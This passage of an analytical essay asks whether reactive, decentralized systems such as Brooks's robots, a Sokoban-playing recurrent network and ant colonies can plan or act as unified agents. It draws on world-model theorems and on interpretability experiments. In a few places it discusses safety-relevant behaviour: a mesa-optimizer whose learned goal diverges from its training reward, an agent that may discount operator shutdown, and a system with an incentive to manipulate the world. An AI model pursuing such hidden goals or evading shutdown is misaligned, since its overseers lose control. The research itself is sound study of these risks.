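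If *r* is 6, the robot should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of coming true. If *r* is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. So as the questioner raises *r* from zero, the robot switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10. A failure rate of 0.1 rules out a wrong choice at either 6 or 7, because the worse option would succeed less than two-thirds as often as the better one. More pushes give a finer estimate. The questioner can repeat the procedure for every action in every state to build a complete model.

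Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a model. This is a strong reply to Brooks because the theorem assumes that the agent has perfect sensors. Even if the robot observes the door perfectly at every moment, it can't tell from the door's present state how often a push will open it, so it must have learned that from somewhere.

The result only partly contradicts Brooks. He objected to explicit representations inside the machine, and the theorem allows the information to be spread across any number of parts in any form. But it rules out a general agent that lacks the information. Kirsh had argued informally for a similar limit with his tea party example, though his argument concerned concepts rather than probabilities.

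Richens and colleagues explain that an older, similar-sounding result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows much less than people have taken it to show. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, so the theorem does not establish that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound gives no information about an agent that can handle only goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues treat one kind of shallow agent separately in their second theorem, where every goal must come true immediately after the agent's first action. Even if an agent is perfect at all such goals, nobody can recover anything about the individual probabilities from its choices.

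Suppose a robot has two buttons and its goal is to have a door open at the next step. It should press the first button whether the buttons work 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. Its table therefore needs to record which button is better, but not how often each button works.

This result is the most favourable one for the safety argument, because much of what Herbert and Genghis did fits an agent with only immediate goals. But it concerns what such an agent needs, and a developer could still build a detailed model into one.

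The corridor robot falls between these cases. Getting from cell 1 to cell 5 takes four steps, but "eventually reach cell 5" is a single sub-goal, so its depth is only 1. The robot's table contains almost no information about how its moves turn out. "Right" is the best entry everywhere whether the wheels slip on 10% or 40% of moves, so nobody could recover the slip rate from the table. The robot can pursue a distant reward without a model because it has only one pair of rewards. A model becomes unavoidable when an agent must handle many multi-stage goals and weigh them against each other.

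### How far the theorem reaches

Real agents won't satisfy the premise exactly, because none is reasonably good at every goal up to some depth. Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents that fall short. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random movement through it, using longer records to make the agents better. At every depth and with every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth the agents could handle, as in the theorem. But a world of 20 states is tiny, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a robot in a kitchen.

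*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since removed two of the assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it can observe everything.

Cifuentes shows that the model can also be recovered from an agent that sometimes acts at random, if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin gets at least half the success of the better option without knowing which option is better, so an agent that has to beat this must favour the better one. The estimate is less precise than for an agent that never acts at random. For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error at depth 101 is about 0.12, compared with about 0.075. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to be so general, because its choices between just two chains of sub-goals are enough to recover the model.

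Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can meet the test goals by wandering at random, because it will eventually reach the right place and nothing penalizes it for taking a long time. The only choice that matters is the first one, between the two options, and the agent has to know the odds to make it. The agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has done so.

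The result is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on someone setting goals in terms of states that the agent can't observe. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may do well without knowing the underlying state of the world, and that penalizing delay might make the theorem false. A robot in an office sees only part of its surroundings and has limited time, so neither version of the theorem describes it closely.

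The theorem has two other gaps that matter for shutdown in particular. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so strictly it doesn't cover worlds with a permanent off switch, because a robot that has been switched off for good can't reach any other state. Its guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an operator intervenes on 1% of occasions, the error bound at depth 100 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating the operator as if they never intervened.

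Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a policy contains the information in a model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The information might be spread through a huge number of trained reflexes, and the agent might never predict anything. Finding out whether a given network plans requires experiments on its internals, and a few such experiments have found planning in networks that nobody built to plan.

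The distinction matters less for safety than it might seem. Richens and colleagues point out that a world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined goal, including goals the agent was never trained on. If a general reactive agent contains such a model, a developer could in principle extract it and attach a planner, producing a deliberative system without training a world model separately. They also see a benefit, because people who want to check whether an agent's plans are safe often lack a good model of its environment, and they could extract one from a capable agent.

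A Roomba without a map has only one job, as does a translation service of the kind Drexler describes, so neither needs to be competent at the range of goals that the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't cover these systems because their jobs are narrow, which has little to do with reactive control. A robot as flexible as Figure advertises would be close to the kind of agent that Richens and colleagues describe if it could reliably do jobs with many stages, whatever the internal design of its controllers.

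## Planning learned by a network of local units

The engineers who built Alfred knew it contained a planner because they had written one. It is harder to tell whether a trained network plans. Researchers have studied this closely in a small network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target.

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box on the nearest target may block the only way to another. Sokoban therefore has many dead ends, unlike Kirsh's jigsaw, which had none. In its general form it is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle.

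### Every square runs the same update

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is laid out like the board, with one unit for each square. In the usual version, each unit has three layers of 32 numbers. A unit updates a layer by combining its own numbers with those of the eight surrounding squares and with the nearby part of the board's image. All units use the same weights. Before each move, the network goes through the three layers in order three times.

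The DRC has no component built to plan or model the world. Its training was also model-free, which means it adjusted the weights to earn more reward without teaching the network to predict the effects of its moves. This makes the DRC a fair test of whether local units can look ahead, though two parts of it are not local. A shortcut gives every unit a summary of the whole board, and a final stage takes input from all the units and picks the move. A DRC without the shortcut learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good, so the shortcut didn't matter much.

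After a billion steps of practice, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in model for simulating moves. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid of units with an ordinary recurrent memory that had no spatial layout, the network solved 74%. The local layout therefore made the network better at this puzzle, which demands foresight.

The DRC also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move. Waiting gave it no new information, so it must have used the time to compute something. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but their evidence was only behavioural, and a large set of learned habits might have produced much the same behaviour.

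### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC for stronger evidence of planning. They set three conditions for calling it a planner: it must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

To find plans, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. Each probe received the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. One kind predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if at all, and the other predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if at all. With 32 numbers and five possible answers, a probe has only 160 weights, too few to do much computation of its own. These probes did far better than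 similar ones given the board directly. Adding the numbers for the surrounding squares hardly helped, so each unit seems to hold the part of the plan that concerns its own square.

Together, the answers for all the squares form arrows across the board, usually in connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the player from reaching the place it needed to push from next. Over later rounds of updates, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. Routes often grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. Bush and colleagues thought this strongly resembled two-ended search, which looks for a route from both ends until the halves meet.

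The researchers then tried to change the plan, using levels they had designed with a short route and a long one. They added numbers to the network's memory that marked the short route as "never" and pointed towards the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence for the third condition, because the network acted on the plan the researchers had inserted.

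The evidence on evaluation was weaker because it rested mostly on examples like the corridor. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) added to it by testing a similar network on hard standard levels. Probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction worked only about half the time, but the success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers could choose whichever of the three other directions worked. A change seemed to take effect only when the new push wouldn't obviously jam the box. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

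### How a path grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), traces how the network's weights produce these plans. The network holds 96 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 hold paths. One such channel is high on every square from which the player will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions, one after the other.

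The paths grow through kernels, the small grids of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. Along a single row, and leaving out turns and much of the network's other machinery, the update for the "right" channel at column *x* is roughly

$$r'(x)=f\big(a\,r(x)+b\,r(x-1)+c\,r(x+1)-w\,[u(x)+d(x)+l(x)]+s(x)\big).$$

Here *r*, *u*, *d* and *l* are the values for right, up, down and left, and *f* keeps the result between −1 and 1. The terms with *b* and *c* extend a path forward and backward by one square. The term with *w* lets the directions at a square suppress each other. The last term, *s*, comes from the board. It is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls.

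Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares to reach a target. Call the squares it will leave A, B, C and D, with the box on A, the corner at C and the target just beyond D. The finished plan is "down" at A and B and "right" at C and D. It forms as follows:

1. The box switches on "down" at A, and the target switches on "right" at D.
2. The forward kernel extends "down" from A to B, while the backward kernel extends "right" from D to C. The two halves now meet, and weaker kernels for turning corners link them.
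3. The same kernels also push "right" from D onto the target and "down" from B into C. A negative signal at the target cancels the first. If there is a wall below C, its negative value counteracts the second. If there is open floor, "down" and "right" compete at C until the stronger one suppresses the other.

Growing the path from the box alone would have taken three extensions instead of one. The real network is more complicated, since the box and the target each switch on several squares initially. But no unit ever needs information about the whole path, just as no landmark in Toto's map needed information about the whole route.

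Walls also let the network prune a path it has already drawn. In one large level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. It hit a wall, turned right and hit another. The negative value at the second wall then spread back along the path, weakening it as far as the junction. From there the path grew in the other direction and soon connected with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its plan straight through the wall. Across many other levels, the same intervention prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones.

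To turn the plan into a move, other channels compute where the player has to walk to make the pushes. Another set of channels picks out the direction planned for the player's current square. Pooling copies this direction to every square, and the final stage reads it.

### Testing the mechanism

If the path channels carry the plan, erasing them should do more damage than erasing other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier updates, so the network had to recompute their values from the current board and its other channels. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

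Editing the channels for box and player movements changed the next move as intended 88.1% of the time. The researchers also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

The researchers used their understanding of the kernels to improve the network. It had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. If each one-square extension kept 90% of the signal, for instance, only about 4% would be left after 30 squares. The researchers strengthened the kernels by multiplying their weights by a constant, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to its appendix, the network solved the level at 1.2 and got stuck in a loop at 1.4. The network also needed a new final stage for boards of this size, because the original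 one accepts only 10 × 10 squares.

The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels, and they can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether the network searches

Some definitions of search require a system to generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan in the DRC, found none, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. The later work describes something between search and habit, in which rival paths compete, but mostly square by square and without a total score for each path.

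One experiment used two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The researchers set the network's memory so that both routes were already drawn except for two squares in each. The network completed both and chose the long one. When the researchers left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short one.

Training had penalized every step, so a player that fully adopted the training objective would have taken the short route both times. The network normally takes short routes only because it usually finishes planning them first. This tendency is a good example of a goal that has no specific location in the network, since no channel stores the length of a path.

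Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal may differ from the one used in training. The DRC forms and revises plans, and it treats path length differently from how its reward does, though harmlessly. But the claim that it has a learned value function is more of an interpretation, because the values in its path channels don't measure how much reward a path will bring. The network is better evidence for learned planning than for a learned goal that could drive behaviour outside the puzzle.

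### Planning in other networks

These findings concern one network design, whose units match the squares of the puzzle's grid. This layout makes paths easy for the network to represent and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

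Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a less puzzle-like task in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Their agents searched a large area for food and water while avoiding predators, seeing only their immediate surroundings and having no explicit world model. The researchers could use an agent's memory to estimate its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, but only if training had also rewarded the agent for reporting its current position. They also didn't edit the predictions to see whether the agent's route changed, so this is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments.

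Du and Chung (2026) returned to the original network in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI agents a trained DRC and asked whether it planned, without giving them internet access or any account of the earlier results. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' main findings. They may have seen the paper in training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2%, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were better at finding signs of future moves than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed the two-ended search. The study adds support for the original findings but doesn't extend them to other networks.

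An explicit world model isn't a reliable sign of how a system works either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three kinds of agent with explicit world models on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some of the agents scored well even though their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. An investigator who looks for a component labelled "world model" could therefore overlook a system that plans without one, or wrongly assume that a system with one depends on accurate predictions many steps ahead.

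### How the DRC differs from Brooks's robots

Unlike Herbert, which kept nothing in memory for more than three seconds, the DRC's units build a plan over several moves and keep it in memory. When the researchers erased that memory from the path channels, the network did much worse on medium-difficulty levels. Memory mattered less on easy levels. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC whose memory they wiped before every move, and it still solved around 95% of them. They made the medium-difficulty set from the levels it couldn't solve.

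Removing memory would not reliably prevent planning, though. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that keeps no memory between moves. Its many layers run one after another before each move, so it could form a new plan each time.

The final stage is a more serious objection to calling the DRC decentralized. It receives numbers from the whole board and chooses the move, so under a strict definition the network has a central controller. But by then the units have already drawn the routes and picked out the next step. Four channels pass this step to the final stage, and editing them changed the move in 99.7% of cases. It is fairer to call only the planning decentralized.

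The units also work together because of how they were trained. They share the same weights, which training adjusted to raise a single score for the whole board. Nobody has shown that separately designed controllers, each with its own purpose, would produce such a plan on their own. Brooks expected planning to emerge from interacting behaviours, but the DRC is evidence for this only when the behaviours are trained together.

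Still, the DRC weakens the safety argument from reactive robots, which depends on no component controlling all of a system's actions. In the DRC, shared training coordinates the local units without such a component, and they produce a plan that every move then follows.

The DRC's lookahead covers only boxes, walls, targets and the player, so like Toto, it could not plan to avoid being shut down. Matarić chose what went into Toto's map, but the DRC learned to plan without anyone choosing to give it a planner. Competition between paths, a central part of its planning, was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

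## When many simple units act as one agent

The units of the Sokoban network plan together because training adjusted them all to raise one score. Ants never train together, and no ant directs the rest, yet a colony can find the shorter of two routes to food. According to *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007), an individual ant has about 20 elementary behaviours and reacts to what is close to it. Naturalists first explained such feats by supposing that each insect pictured the finished result, or that the queen gathered information and gave orders, but later research found no supervisor.

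The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed a better explanation in 1959, while studying how termites build. He called it stigmergy. An insect changes its surroundings, and the change prompts the next action, by the same insect or another. Wasps build their nests this way. A wasp feels the edge of the comb with its antennae and is much more likely to add a cell in a corner that already has three walls than to start a new row. Each new cell changes the edge, which affects where the next one will go. Garnier and colleagues describe simulated wasps that sense only the 26 cells around them and still build nests much like real ones. Herbert's can similarly prompted a single robot's next action, but in a colony the changes also coordinate thousands of insects.

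### How ants choose the shorter bridge

An ant that finds food walks home laying a trail of pheromone, a scent that attracts other ants. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his collaborators connected ant nests to food by a bridge with two branches. When the branches were equally long, most of the ants ended up on one of them, and each branch was favored about half the time. A few more ants had happened to take the favored branch early on, their pheromone drew others, and the difference grew. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989), one branch was shorter, and the colony usually settled on it.

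Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, gave the formula that researchers usually cite for the choice at the fork. If *S* and *L* are the amounts of scent on the short and long branches, the next ant takes the short one with probability

$$P_{\text{short}}=\frac{(h+S)^a}{(h+S)^a+(h+L)^a}.$$

The constant *h* sets how much scent is needed to make the choice clearly non-random, and *a* sets how sharply ants favour the stronger trail. An *a* of about 2 fits the bridge experiments, while a corridor experiment gave 4.

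Suppose *h* is 20 and each crossing leaves one unit of scent. Ten ants set out, five on each branch. The five on the short branch reach the food and come back the same way while the others are still walking, so the short branch now has 10 units and the long one has 5. The next ant to leave the nest takes the short branch with probability 30² / (30² + 25²), or 59%. This slight preference adds to the head start. Once there are 100 units on the short branch and 40 on the long one, the short branch holds 71% of the scent but attracts 80% of the ants, so its share keeps rising. If *a* were 1, it would attract only 67%, and its share would tend to shrink.

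Ants on the shorter branch return sooner, so scent builds up faster on that branch. The colony can therefore compare the branches without any ant comparing them, and most ants need not walk both.

The formula describes where ants end up at a fork, which isn't quite the same as the rule each ant follows. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had already crossed it. Over some 600,000 observations, an ant's average turn was proportional to the difference between the scent on its left and right, divided by the total. The largest turns averaged about 35 degrees, so twice as much scent on the left would turn an ant about 12 degrees left. This is a mild response, in effect an *a* of 1. But the random errors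 in an ant's walk partly cancel out over many steps while its small, steady bias adds up, so it reaches the fork on the favoured side more often than its turning rule alone would suggest. Simulated ants with this rule still put about 70% of their traffic on one branch.

So even the preference that drives the colony's decision is only partly inside the ant. The details are still unsettled. In a dissertation on the same model, von Thienen found that the model doesn't reproduce the bridge results when its constants are measured from the ants' responses to scent. In another species, *Lasius niger*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that ants turning round partway along a branch did much more to select the shorter path than trail-laying in both directions.

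The colony finds the shorter path if both are there from the start, but it doesn't reliably switch to a better one that appears later, and this weakness matters for whether to call it goal-directed. When Goss and colleagues gave a colony only a long path at first, and added a shorter one after the ants had established a trail, most of the ants usually stayed on the long one. The formula explains this, because with 200 units of scent on the old path and none on the new one, an ant tries the new one with a probability of 20² / (20² + 220²), which is less than 1%.

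### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Longhorn crazy ants, which are about three millimetres long, work together to carry food too heavy for one ant. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) uses this behaviour to compare individuals and groups on the same problem. They had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only with an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

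The researchers built the maze in different sizes for ants and people. Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) tested single ants, groups of about 7 and groups of about 80, along with single people, groups of 6 to 9 and groups of 26. The ants mistook the load for food, and their nest lay beyond the last slit. The people pulled on handles that measured force. Some of the human groups wore masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants did.

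Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives these success rates:

| Solvers | Solved the maze |
| --- | --- |
| Single ants | very few |
| About 7 ants | about half, eventually |
| About 80 ants | all, given enough tries |
| Single people | about 60% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people who could not talk | about 17% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people who could talk | about 75% in under 13 attempts |

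The ants had no such limit on attempts, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. People did better than ants on average, though the best groups of ants beat the worst groups of people. As groups grew, ants improved a great deal, while people who couldn't talk got worse because they tended to agree quickly on whatever move looked most obvious.

A simple simulation reproduced the ants' performance. Each ant that takes hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that it mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving, and it does so more strongly in a larger group. With seven ants, each newcomer jerks the load about, and the load wanders almost at random into dead ends. With eighty, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load keeps moving, and when it hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening. Occasionally it drifts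 off the wall and hits it somewhere else, which keeps the load from circling forever.

Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that belongs to the group. No ant remembers which way the load was going, but every ant holding it can feel which way it is moving. The goal belongs to individual ants as well as the group, since every newcomer pulls towards the nest. Each ant in the maze has roughly the right aim but lacks the persistence to achieve it alone, whereas at the bridge no ant aims at the shorter path.

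Groups of the same species can carry a load around an obstacle without any ant needing to detect it. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) describes how a group whose path to the nest is blocked stops pushing straight ahead and swings the load from side to side, in wide, nearly regular movements, until it clears the edge. Averaging the preferred directions of ants that all know the way home couldn't produce this, because the group would keep pressing the load against the obstacle. When a wall stood between Allen and its goal, Allen got stuck in just that way and abandoned the goal.

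*Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes the whole carrying group by the physics of "a single effective agent". This is a claim about movement, and a similar claim could be true of a rolling ball. But it does mean that one can predict the load's movement without considering the individual ants.

It may also be possible to steer the load without controlling the ants. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives*, researchers attached a load to a hinge and had a small robot tug on it as an informed ant would. Reversing the load took as much force as two or three ants exert. Groups of intermediate size responded most, while small groups moved erratically and large ones held their course. If robots were built on this rule, the largest groups would be the most useful to their operator and also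 the hardest to redirect.

### Clearing the way in advance

In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) report that some longhorn crazy ants in a carrying party don't carry, but instead remove bits of gravel from the path ahead, well before the load arrives. To study this, they pinned a piece of food in place, scattered small beads around it, and recorded ants removing 292 beads in 25 experiments. The ants cleared a path toward the nest.

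The ants' obstacle clearing looks like planning, and it saves time when the load is large. Carrying a large piece of food through a narrow corridor typically took 13 seconds when the corridor was empty and 182 seconds when it was full of beads. Ants carrying crumbs needed only one or two seconds either way. The ants also cleared selectively, removing 259 beads in four experiments with a large piece of food but only 12 in six experiments with the same food in crumbs.

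Fresh scent on the ground prompts ants to clear beads from the route of a large load. Other ants dab down this scent while recruiting help for the load, and an ant that comes across fresh scent and a bead tends to remove the bead. The ant doesn't need to see the load or work out where it will go. Fonio and colleagues found that ants that had never encountered the load also cleared beads, and that some did so when there was no load at all.

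Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal of clearing a path exists only at the level of the group. Their experiments are good evidence that individual ants don't have this goal. It is less certain that the group does, because nobody has tested whether the ants would stop clearing if it began to slow the load down. They might well carry on, just as the corridor robot would keep pulling out a plug that no longer did anything. If so, the foresight would come from the evolution of the reflex.

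### Marching in a circle

Scent trails also serve army ants well most of the time. *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) describes a species whose colonies have up to 200,000 foragers and bring in more than 3,000 prey items an hour. By following their rules for moving along a trail, the ants form lanes that minimize congestion, though no ant knows anything about the traffic as a whole.

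These ants are nearly blind and depend on scent and touch. If an accident separates a group from the rest of the raid, the ants at the front may find and follow the trail of those at the back. The column then closes into a ring, called an ant mill, and the ants may march around it until they die of exhaustion.

Each lap makes the ring harder to leave. The bridge formula describes a different species, but it gives an idea of how quickly this happens. After 100 crossings of a point on the ring, an ant there would turn onto unmarked ground with probability 20² / (20² + 120²), or 2.7%. After 1,000 crossings, the probability would be about 0.04%.

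An ant in a mill follows the scent and adds to it, just as it would on a good trail. At the bridge, this helps the colony because scent builds up faster on the shorter branch. On the ring, scent builds up because ants are walking there, and it has nothing to do with food or the way home. A rule of this kind is therefore neither safe nor dangerous in itself. An engineer can't predict from the rule alone what a thousand units following it will do, because that depends on what the shared marks track.

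### Two units and a shared function

Local changes are sure to combine into a system-wide trend if each one lowers the value of the same function of the whole system. The system will then reduce that function until no unit can reduce it further. Without such a function, the system may cycle repeatedly through the same states.

A Hopfield network, a simple neural network, shows both cases with only two units. Each unit is in state +1 or −1, and they take turns updating. To update, a unit multiplies the other unit's state by a fixed weight and takes the sign of the result as its new state. It copies the other unit if the weight is +1 and takes the opposite state if the weight is −1.

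In the symmetric network both weights are +1. In the opposed network the first unit copies the second, but the second does the opposite of the first. Both networks below start with the first unit at +1 and the second at −1:

| Update | Unit that updates | Symmetric weights | Opposed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 1 | first | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| 2 | second | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |
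| 3 | first | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| 4 | second | −1, −1 | +1, −1 |

The symmetric network settles after one update, while the opposed network returns to its starting state after four and repeats the same four states forever.

The function behind the symmetric case is

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\,s_i s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is the state of unit *i* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to unit *j*. For two units that copy each other this is just $-s_1s_2$, which is 1 when they disagree and −1 when they agree. In a network of any size, as long as each pair of units gives each other the same weight, a unit that flips lowers *E* by twice the size of its input. There are only finitely many states, so the flipping has to stop. Neither unit computes *E* or has any information about it, but an observer could predict where the network will end up by assuming that it is trying to make *E* small. In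 the opposed network no such function can exist, because something that falls at every step can't be back at its old value after four.

The guarantee is easy to lose. If both units of the symmetric network update at the same moment, each copies the other's old state, so they keep swapping states forever. Decentralized systems often have no common clock, which makes simultaneous updates less likely, but delays between units could cause the same problem. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since a noisy system may reduce some function reasonably well even if a few of its steps increase it.

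Units can settle at a point where none can improve matters alone, even though a better point exists. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two agents that have the same goal. Each picks 0 or 1. Both get a payoff of 2 if they both pick 1, a payoff of 1 if they both pick 0, and nothing if they differ. If they are both at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. The pair therefore doesn't behave as one agent with the shared goal, just as a colony stuck on the long bridge doesn't behave as an agent seeking the shortest path. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair would act as one if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. That requires some ability to predict the other unit, which reactive units don't have.

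Finding a function that always falls is also too easy to be a test of agency. A burning candle steadily reduces its own height, but we don't consider it an agent. A useful test must show whether treating the group as an agent lets us predict anything new.

### When a group counts as an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues build such a test. They start from a detailed model of every member of a group, then look for a simpler model in which one actor with one goal replaces some or all of them. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how it responds to interventions, such as a change in what its actions lead to. Making corresponding changes to the two models should therefore give the same result. This test applies the idea behind the tests for single agents, such as the light-seeking robot, to groups.

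Their main example is the actor-critic system, in which the actor follows the critic's predictions of reward. Suppose action A earns a reward 70% of the time and action B 40% of the time. A well-trained critic rates them at 0.7 and 0.4, and the actor picks A. If the environment then changes so that A earns a reward only 20% of the time, the critic's prediction for A becomes wrong. The critic lowers its rating of A to 0.2, and the actor switches to B. A model that treats the whole system as a single agent that wants reward predicts both choices without including the critic.

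Modeling the actor and critic as a single agent matters for safety because it reveals an incentive that inspecting each part separately would miss. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives examines which variables it could influence to better achieve its goal. Applying this method to the actor and the critic separately shows no incentive for either to manipulate the state of the world, but applying it to the single agent in the simpler model shows that the system does have that incentive.

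The example assumes that both parts have finished adapting each time. If the critic stopped learning before the change, its rating of A would stay at 0.7 and the actor would keep choosing A. In groups that keep learning, strategies can cycle as each adapts to the others, like the states of the opposed network. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models don't capture this because they describe settled outcomes.

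To show that being one agent can be a matter of degree, they also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and lose from the world's total. In the detailed model every citizen is a player. In the simple one each country *c* is a single agent that chooses its pollution $q_c$ to maximize

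$$U_c=A_cq_c-B_cq_c^2-D_cQ^2,$$

where *Q* is the world total and the other letters stand for the country's preferences. The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into preferences for the countries, and tested the predictions on 500 more. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any change:

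| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit. The sum of functions of this form has the same form, so here the country is exactly an agent. The remaining error comes from training the network. Under the median rule, the middle vote wins, and a tax can change whose vote that is. Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

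The exact result for the first rule is more convincing than the percentages. For any five levels of pollution, some set of preferences for the five countries would produce them, and the network could use information about every citizen in the world to find those preferences. It could therefore have got a low error by learning how pollution responds to taxes, even if the countries don't behave like agents. The poor result for random dictators has a similar explanation, since no model could predict a random draw it can't observe. A harder test would let the network set each country's preferences using only those of its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and its citizens are very unlike ants because they are perfectly rational.

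### What Proposition 16 rules out

The view that local control prevents dangerous optimization has lacked anything like a proof. The closest candidate is a short result, Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16. Roughly, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its components ever changes its own rule.

A non-trivial agent has to respond differently to the same observations in at least two circumstances, as the actor-critic system does when the payoffs change. The proposition then has three conditions:

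1. The simple model of the group makes correct predictions, and every change that someone could make in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
2. The simple model's summary of what the group observes loses no information, so that two different situations never get the same description.
3. Each component that makes up the supposed agent has a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system.

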